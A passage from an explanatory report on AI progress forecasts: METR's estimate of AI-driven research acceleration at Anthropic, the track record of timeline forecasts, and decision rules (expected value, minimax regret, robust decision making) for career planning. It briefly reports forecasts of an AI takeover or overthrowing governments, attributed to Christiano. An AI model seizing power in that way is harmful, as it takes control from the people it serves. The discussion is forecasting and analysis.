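| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5–1.7 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7–2.0 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2–2.6 times |

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so these speed-ups would fade unless AI's help kept growing. Cotra allows for this and guesses that researchers would now have to work about ten times as fast to sustain a doubling, though she says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

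### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal records on benchmark scores, training, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data include three models that the company finished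 training between July and October and had not released.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would therefore have sped up research by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.2 if the pace rose 1.3-fold, and 2.1 if it tripled. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the reasoning, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

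So far AI mostly assists human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Staff also described early signs of AI doing parts of model training more independently.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was not yet that large. Brinsa writes that in a private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the study, thinks they have crossed it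 by now.

### How far the estimate could move

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these versions fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. A planner should therefore treat 1.9 as one reasonable estimate among several.

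The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the leaders. If Anthropic's normal pace before October 2025 was a third higher than its measured pace, the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one falls from 1.9 to 1.4.

In the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster progress might be a single jump caused by a one-off increase in model size, because Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models and was probably about five times larger. Such an increase brings future gains forward but cannot continue at that rate. METR thought a lasting change looked more likely given the newer unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with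 a jump at Mythos and a steeper line after it, and both features fit well. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, so the jump explains only some of the acceleration.

The index could overstate the capability of Anthropic's models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the company may tune its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch AI's independent tests. If that tuning increased over time, it would raise the index's growth rate as well as its scores.

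The index consists largely of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR warns that it may have overstated the acceleration if progress is slower on messier work. But METR could also have understated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, ETV Bharat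 reports. That reason is believable, but the 80% figure remains the opinion of a well-placed observer. METR's team was divided, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic employees who used the best internal model in October estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. These numbers come largely from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence.

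People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks and could use AI on a random selection of them. They believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Models have improved a lot since, so the trial doesn't show whether AI helps now, but people may still misjudge the size of the effect. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

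It is also unclear what poll respondents mean by "12 times". An earlier Anthropic survey reported a fourfold gain, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the survey mostly captured impressions and did not correspond to any particular measure of productivity. Cotra points out that 12 is close to the tenfold speed-up her model requires, but an emoji poll and a rough model can easily agree by chance.

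Counts of code are more reliable but measure a narrower activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) assumed that the code was as good as before and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling researchers' output would speed up overall progress by only 20 to 30%, so AI's effect on the whole company could be modest even if Kwa is right.

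### Whether extra spending explains the acceleration

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI.

Imas and Garicano could be right about total inputs even though METR is right that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic also pays for experiments, data, staff and the running of AI agents, and spending on any of these could have accelerated while training compute stayed on its old trend. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

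The two accounts may also classify the same spending differently. When Anthropic pays for the chips that run thousands of coding agents, an economist can accurately record an increase in inputs, and METR can just as accurately record AI doing research.

Planners need to know what would happen if spending stopped growing. Progress would probably fall back towards its old pace if Imas and Garicano are right, but it might hold up better if METR is right, because each model would still help to build the next. Even a strong feedback effect would weaken if investors cut budgets, though, because AI researchers need chips too. Nobody has yet observed the feedback without fast-growing budgets.

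### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam thinks the whole debate relies too much on benchmarks and prefers the figures companies release about their own work. In September, OpenAI released monthly success rates for January to July, and in November it extended the series and revised the method. Google released similar figures for a single period with its Gemini Argon model.

Naam derives 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google from these figures. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

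OpenAI's October success rates, 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones, allow a rough check of Naam's figure. If METR's success curve passes through the midpoints of those two ranges, its steepness, b, is about 0.66. The 50% horizon is then about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes. That matches, although his figure includes an upward adjustment that this calculation leaves out. The calculation also extrapolates to tasks about ten times shorter than those it is based on.

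At 50% success the gap is smaller. The 40 hours from METR's November test are some 18 times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI.

#### Ambiguous requests

Some real requests are too vague for anyone to complete as written, or ask for something impossible. These failures lower the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours on clear requests, b is 1, and a fixed share of requests at every length can't be completed.

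| Share of hopeless requests | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 60 minutes |
| 5% | 3.6 hours | 45 minutes |
| 10% | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 2.8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 2.4 hours | Never reaches 80% |

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for hopeless requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He says other reasonable allowances would not much change his conclusions. The table shows that the 16-minute figure could easily be half or double, but neither change would close a 33-fold gap. A manager who wants to hand over a whole job should keep the hopeless requests in the calculation, since vague instructions are part of the job.

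#### Task mix and task length

OpenAI's average also depends on which tasks its researchers give to agents. If half the tasks were monitoring training runs (79% success) and half were writing model-serving code (25%), the average would be 52%. If serving code rose to three-quarters, the average would fall to under 39% even if the AI hadn't changed. Researchers probably hand over harder work as agents get better, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also avoid handing over tasks they expect agents to fail, which would make the agents look better than they are.

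Task lengths are also measured differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert might need only a tenth as long. If OpenAI's times are for its own experts, a tenfold correction would reduce Naam's gap from 33-fold to about threefold. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, that would cut real work's lag behind the benchmark from nearly 22 months to about seven.

#### Whether the gap is widening

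A constant lag would not undermine most long-term forecasts, but Naam argues that the lag is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

Over a longer period, OpenAI's figures look more consistent with the benchmark trend. If the success curve kept the same shape while success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from March to October, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold with b at 0.66 and nearly threefold with b at 1. A doubling time of 4.3 months would give 3.1-fold growth over those seven months. Naam could still be right about June to October if most of the improvement came in the spring, or if agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't settle the question.

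Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less detail about such work. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic did report that Claude completed 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is fast progress on messy work, but without task lengths it cannot be used to confirm or refute the figures from OpenAI and Google.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

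Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with similar index scores can therefore perform quite differently on real work.

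The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. These weaknesses affect whether AI speeds up its own development, because someone has to decide which of many easy experiments is worth running. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the models are not weak at everything Epoch does.

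### Planning with evidence that points both ways

AI can speed up research a good deal without being reliable. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and writing the request and checking the result takes 15 minutes. When the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The average time is 15 + 0.54 × 180, or about 112 minutes, which is 1.6 times as fast as working alone. Naam's figures are therefore compatible with METR's, but they are stronger evidence against forecasts in which AI soon runs research with nobody checking it.

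Planners should avoid counting the speed-up twice. If AI has sped up progress since late 2025, trends fitted to models from that period already include the effect. Someone who halves the recent doubling time of the time horizon on the grounds that AI now builds AI is assuming a further acceleration, which METR considers a significant risk but has not observed.

As with the doubling time, the uncertainty matters much more for long plans. At 1.1 times the old pace, six months yields about seven months' worth of progress, and at 2.9 times it yields about 17. Over four years, the range is 4.4 to 11.6 years' worth, before any compounding. A student choosing a degree should therefore check that the choice makes sense at both ends of that range.

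Which evidence is most useful also depends on what the planner is exposed to. A firm that wants to delegate its own work should give more weight to the results from OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI, and try agents on a sample of its own tasks. A security team has more reason to plan around METR's figure, because an attacker can try thousands of times and needs to succeed only once.

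## How accurate and how stable forecasts have been

Few planners can analyse METR's data or visit an AI company, so most rely on someone else's forecast. Enough AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes to compare forecasters. Most of these forecasts covered only one to three years, but decisions about a degree or a mortgage depend on what happens over much longer periods.

### Forecasts of capability

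Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts took many of its predictions from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

Some of the largest misses Todd found were in mathematics. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with checkable answers, he forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

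Forecasts about software were also too low. Most panellists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Company leaders were the exception. Todd reckons that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. But company forecasts can be hard to score. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it were more precise and came with intermediate predictions.

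The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in its 2022 tournament of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Many of these misses may come from a single mistake about one trend rather than from independent errors. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend did last, and many of his forecasts were too low as a result.

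### A survey that came closer

Epoch AI examined a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
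| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch judged the median forecast fairly close on every benchmark except Cybench. It later corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which means that forecast was also too low, by nearly 13 points. Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench had based their forecasts on the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in scores. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might also be good at cyberattacks.

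The respondents were not typical. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Some also benefited from answering late. Several weeks after releasing the survey, the AI Digest updated its reference figures to reflect OpenAI's o3 model, which had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

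In one-year forecasts, people who expected machines to replace workers by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected this later, so a good one-year record is weak evidence about whose long-range date to trust. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about when machines will replace workers, because they disagree about how much the scores mean.

### Forecasts of economic and social effects

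Forecasters have also underestimated revenue. Many in the AI Digest survey assumed it would grow two- to threefold in 2025, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Todd reports that superforecasters then expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

Revenue shows what customers pay for AI, not how it affects the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. People who predicted rapid disruption have done worse. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years. That did not happen. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on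 a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. Hinton was much closer about the technology, since regulators have now approved around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans.

An unsigned website, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), shows the same pattern among famous predictions. By August, it had settled five, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses included a prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate careful forecasters are.

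Some effects are so hard to measure that judgments of a forecast's accuracy can change sharply. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress up to early 2026 had been about 65% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario. But the blog Second Thoughts noted that, by the project's own estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. After METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put the boost five months ahead of the scenario. AI had improved in the meantime, but nobody had a reliable measurement at either date.

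### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecast can also be too certain or not certain enough. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers of his website to give 90% confidence intervals for 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming competition.

He could show overconfidence without waiting for the results. If people's 90% intervals were reliable, about nine in ten would contain the true answer. But the intervals overlapped so little that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. The same overconfidence appeared on every question, both among people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and among those who thought it a fad.

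If a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve and their "90%" intervals contain the answer half the time, the intervals would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. Carlini's readers may have answered quickly, so a professional's ranges may need less widening. His result is still a reason to average several forecasts, which tends to widen the range.

### Why Cotra's 2020 forecast was too late

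A forecaster can get most of a model right and still miss the date by decades. In 2020 Cotra estimated when AI would match human abilities from the amount of computation needed to train it. She used comparisons with the human brain to guess how much that would be. She then estimated how fast "effective compute" was growing, meaning the computation available multiplied by how efficiently developers could use it. In simplified form, the waiting time in years is

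t = log(F / C) / log(g)

where F is the effective compute required, C is the amount available now and g is the factor by which it grows each year. Her median date was around 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with data for 2020 to 2025. Her estimates of companies' willingness to spend and the falling price of computation were close, but she had not allowed for longer training runs. Her largest error was underestimating improvements in methods. She expected them to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured gain was about 200%.

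Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of how much less computation developers needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model. Matching that model was easy by then, and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

Suppose F is 10¹² times C and computing power alone grows 3.6-fold a year. If methods improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year and the wait is about 18 years. If they improve by 200%, it grows 10.8-fold and the wait is under 12 years. Changing this one poorly researched input therefore moves the date by about six years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that a successor to Cotra's model, which originally gave 2040, gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer data.

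### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough for outsiders to follow every change. The table gives median dates for the arrival of AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. The dates come from the project's own history and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
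|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

*AI 2027* based its scenario on the single most likely year, which was earlier than either forecaster's median. In December 2025 the project released a new model that, with median settings, put the arrival of a superhuman coder in 2032 instead of 2027 or 2028. Several newspapers compared the scenario's most likely year with the new model's output, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than three years.

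Most of the December change came from modelling rather than new evidence. The forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. By April they had shortened their timelines again, because METR's trend was steeper on its new test and the latest models had kept pace with that trend. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon a fully automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

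Then METR's study suggested that AI was already speeding up research a good deal. In Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

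Lifland and colleagues supported their update with several extrapolations, most of which pointed to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But many of these used METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about its own staff and research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong.

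Other forecasters changed direction too. Wiblin (2026) describes how timelines across the field shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and by the end of that year were longer than they had been before the release.

Even good forecasters can make large revisions. If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, today's figure equals the average of the figures they might give later, so the chance that a probability p ever rises to a higher value q is at most p/q. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of expert-level AI by January 2029. The chance that this figure would ever reach 50% could have been as high as 0.28/0.5, or 56%. A planner who relied on the forecast should have recognized that it might well change that much.

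### Christiano's November predictions

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also gave much-quoted forecasts that month, speaking for himself. He had previously argued that AI progress would speed up gradually. Now he saw a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He estimated the risk of an actual AI takeover in 2027 at about 10%, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also described a takeover as something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and easily as they could, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

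These estimates are easy to confuse. The one-in-three estimate is about what AI could do, while the 10% estimate is about what it would do in 2027. The coin-flip estimate has no deadline and is based on people being less careful than Christiano hopes they will be.

Other informed people expect slower progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even those who worry most about AI mostly think such extreme risks are years away rather than months. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated the question in late November, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz agrees that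 timelines should have shortened but thinks some people have shortened theirs too much.

If the predicted events do not happen in 2027, that would be only modest evidence against these forecasters. Suppose one person gives an event a 50% chance of happening in 2027 and another gives it 5%. If it does not happen, the odds that the first person is the better forecaster are multiplied by 0.50/0.95, which roughly halves them. If Christiano said 10% and someone else said 1%, the odds favoring Christiano would fall by only about a tenth. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz compares this with Nate Silver's forecast of the 2016 US election, which gave Donald Trump a real chance when others gave him almost none.

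### Whether to correct today's forecasts

Even if most capability forecasts have been too low, moving a new one earlier makes sense only if the forecaster is still making the same mistake. Todd says that he had started to trust the faster trend by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

Adjusting a forecast for the error in an earlier one can make it less accurate. The AI Digest respondents' forecast for the end of 2025 was too low by a factor of 1.9. Todd's median forecast for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is $225 billion, and he suspects it may be too high. Multiplying it by 1.9 to correct for the earlier error would give about $430 billion, but if revenue grew from July's $100 billion at 2025's rapid pace, it would reach only about $190 billion by December.

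Forecasts made after forecasters had seen their earlier errors are a better test, but still an inconclusive one, because some of the people who followed AI most closely were surprised again in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, well below what METR's estimate implies. A planner can reasonably raise a forecast of next year's benchmark scores if its author ignored the recent trend. There is much less reason to adjust forecasts of jobs or GDP, where the people who expected little change have been right so far.

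A planner also should not change strategy with every forecast revision. Suppose a charity read *AI 2027* in April 2025 and funded only projects that would finish within two years. It then switched to five-year projects when the new model came out in December, and cancelled them in November 2026. It would have changed strategy twice in under a year and paid for long projects that never had time to produce anything. Yet Kokotajlo's 80% range at the start of 2026 already ran from 2027 to after 2050. If the charity had planned for that range from the start, it would have had some projects of each length and could have moved money between them in November without abandoning either.

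## Rules for choosing when probabilities are disputed

A planner who accepts a wide range of dates still has to choose between plans whose benefits come at different times. There are several rules for making that choice, and following different ones can lead to opposite plans.

A first-year university student who wants to help make AI safe could sprint, which means training full-time in machine learning and starting safety research as soon as possible. Or they could invest slowly, finishing their degree and helping to build up the field. The table gives guesses, in arbitrary units, of how much good each plan would do, depending on when transformative AI arrives.

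| Plan | AI arrives soon | AI arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Slow investment | 0 | 50 |

### Expected value and the break-even probability

The standard rule is to choose the plan with the higher expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If both scenarios are equally likely, the sprint has an expected value of 3.5 and the slow investment 25.

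Since people dispute the probability, the student can instead ask how likely an early arrival would have to be for the two plans to tie. If p is the chance that AI arrives soon, they tie when

5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p)

which gives 5p = 48(1 − p), so p = 48/53, or about 91%. This is the break-even probability. Suppose "soon" means by the end of 2030. Ord's forecast puts the chance of that at about 20%, Alexander's at 36%, and Kokotajlo's, from the start of 2026, at 50%. All three forecasts favour the slow investment, and so would a forecast of 80%. The student apparently has no need to decide who is right.

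But suppose the sprint would be worth 20 if AI came soon, because safety researchers are scarce, and the slow investment would be worth only 10 if AI came later. The plans are now equally good when 20p = 8(1 − p), so the break-even probability is 8/28, or about 29%. Investing is still the better plan under Ord's forecast, but the sprint is better under Alexander's and Kokotajlo's.

| Payoffs | Break-even probability |
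|---|---|
| Original | 91% |
| Sprint worth 20 instead of 5 if AI arrives soon | 71% |
| Investment worth 10 instead of 50 if AI arrives later | 62% |
| Both changes | 29% |

In general, the break-even probability of early arrival is L / (E + L), where E is the sprint's advantage if AI arrives early and L is the investment's advantage if it arrives late. The choice depends on the payoffs as much as on the forecast, so a student who spends a month reading timeline forecasts also needs to estimate the payoffs carefully.

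Expected value also works better for some planners than for others. A foundation that funds a hundred projects can accept many failures if a few successes make up for them. Someone with one career and one set of savings may sensibly accept a lower average result to avoid a disastrous one.

### Why the highest estimate tends to disappoint

Estimates can mislead a planner even if they are as likely to be too low as too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to do worse than its estimate. That option often ranks first partly because its estimate was too high. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the error in each estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average.

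The 50 in the student's table may well be an error of this kind. *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends moving a rough estimate towards a prior, meaning what similar projects usually achieve. It gives the example of a beer-rating website that in effect adds ten average reviews to every beer. If the average review is 3.66 out of 5, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with a hundred scores 4.88.

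For estimates with bell-curve errors, GiveWell uses a formula that it asked Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, to work out. The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the average for similar projects, s is how widely they vary, x is the estimate and e is its likely error. Suppose slow investments by students are usually worth about 5, with a standard deviation of 5, and the error in the student's estimate of 50 has a standard deviation of 25. The adjusted figure is then 6.7. If the other payoffs stay the same, the break-even probability falls from 91% to 49%.

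The prior is a guess. GiveWell points out that the beer website doesn't justify adding ten reviews rather than one or a hundred, and that it is often unclear which projects count as similar. Some careers do many times as much good as others, so the student might prefer to adjust in multiples. If they trust the prior and their own estimate equally, the 50 becomes √(5 × 50), or about 16, which gives a break-even probability of 73%. Both adjustments weaken the case for investing, but by very different amounts.

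### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is a way to choose a plan without using probabilities. Regret is the gap between what a plan yields in a scenario and what the best plan for that scenario would have yielded. The planner finds each plan's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the plan for which it is smallest.

| Payoffs and plan | Regret if AI arrives soon | Regret if AI arrives later | Largest regret |
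|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs, sprint | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Original payoffs, slow investment | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Revised payoffs, sprint | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revised payoffs, slow investment | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The rule selects investing under the original payoffs and sprinting under the revised ones. It doesn't require agreement about timelines, but its result depends just as heavily on the guesses about payoffs.

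With two plans and two scenarios, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as maximizing expected value with a 50% chance for each scenario. That is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities, but most planners know something. With the original payoffs, a student following minimax regret would invest even if they were 99% sure that AI would arrive soon.

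The rule becomes more useful if the student can divide their time. If each plan's payoff is proportional to the time spent on it, the student minimizes their largest regret by spending about 9% of their time on the sprint with the original payoffs, or 71% with the revised ones. Each share is one minus the break-even probability for those payoffs. In practice, payoffs may not be proportional to time, because half a degree may be worth much less than half of a full one.

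A more serious objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change its recommendation. Take the revised payoffs and add a third plan, in which the student borrows heavily to found a research institute. This plan would be worth 40 if AI came later, but −25 if AI came soon, because the institute would collapse and cause other people's projects to fail. The largest regrets are now 38 for the sprint, 30 for the slow investment and 45 for the institute. The slow investment now has the smallest maximum regret, so the student should switch to it from the sprint, even though they will not found the institute. Gray's *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance* compares eight rules for choosing without probabilities and finds that only minimax regret has this flaw.

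A defender might answer that the institute shows how much the student could achieve if AI came late, so missing that chance should count as a larger loss. This makes some sense if the institute is a real possibility. But counting the loss this way lets whoever lists the options influence the result.

### Robust decision making

Another approach is to look for a plan that does acceptably in many different futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed this approach, called robust decision making, for long-range policy problems. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests across a wide range of futures, rather than what the future will bring.

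In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes a method that uses computers to test plans against a very large number of possible futures, without first settling on a prediction. Analysts look for the conditions in which a plan fails and then try to improve it. The student can do a small version by hand, with four futures and a third plan that splits their time equally between the other two.

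| Plan | Soon, full sprint worth 5 | Soon, full sprint worth 20 | Later, full investment worth 10 | Later, full investment worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow investment | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Half of each | 2.5 | 10 | 6 | 26 |

If the student considers anything below 2.5 a failure, only the mixed plan passes in all four futures. The sprint fails whenever AI arrives late, and the slow investment fails whenever AI arrives early.

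The next step is to look for what could make the mixed plan fail. The table assumes that studying half-time produces half the benefit. If AI arrives later and a full investment would be worth 10, the mixed plan stays above 2.5 only if half-time study produces at least 15% of the full benefit. The student can investigate that by talking to people who studied part-time. Perhaps the method's greatest strength is that it replaces a question nobody can answer, when transformative AI will arrive, with one the planner can investigate.

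The mixed plan is safer but has a lower expected value. With the original payoffs and an even chance of each scenario, its expected value is about 14, compared with 25 for the slow investment. Whether any plan is acceptable also depends on the minimum payoff the student sets. If they insisted on at least 4 in every future, no division of their time would pass, because none guarantees more than about 3.8.

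Analysts also have to choose which futures to test. If they leave out any arrival before 2028 because it seems far-fetched, they in effect give it a probability of zero. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends using several models and involving experts, decision-makers and the public in the deliberation. That makes it more likely that someone will object to a missing future, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of it.

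### Option value

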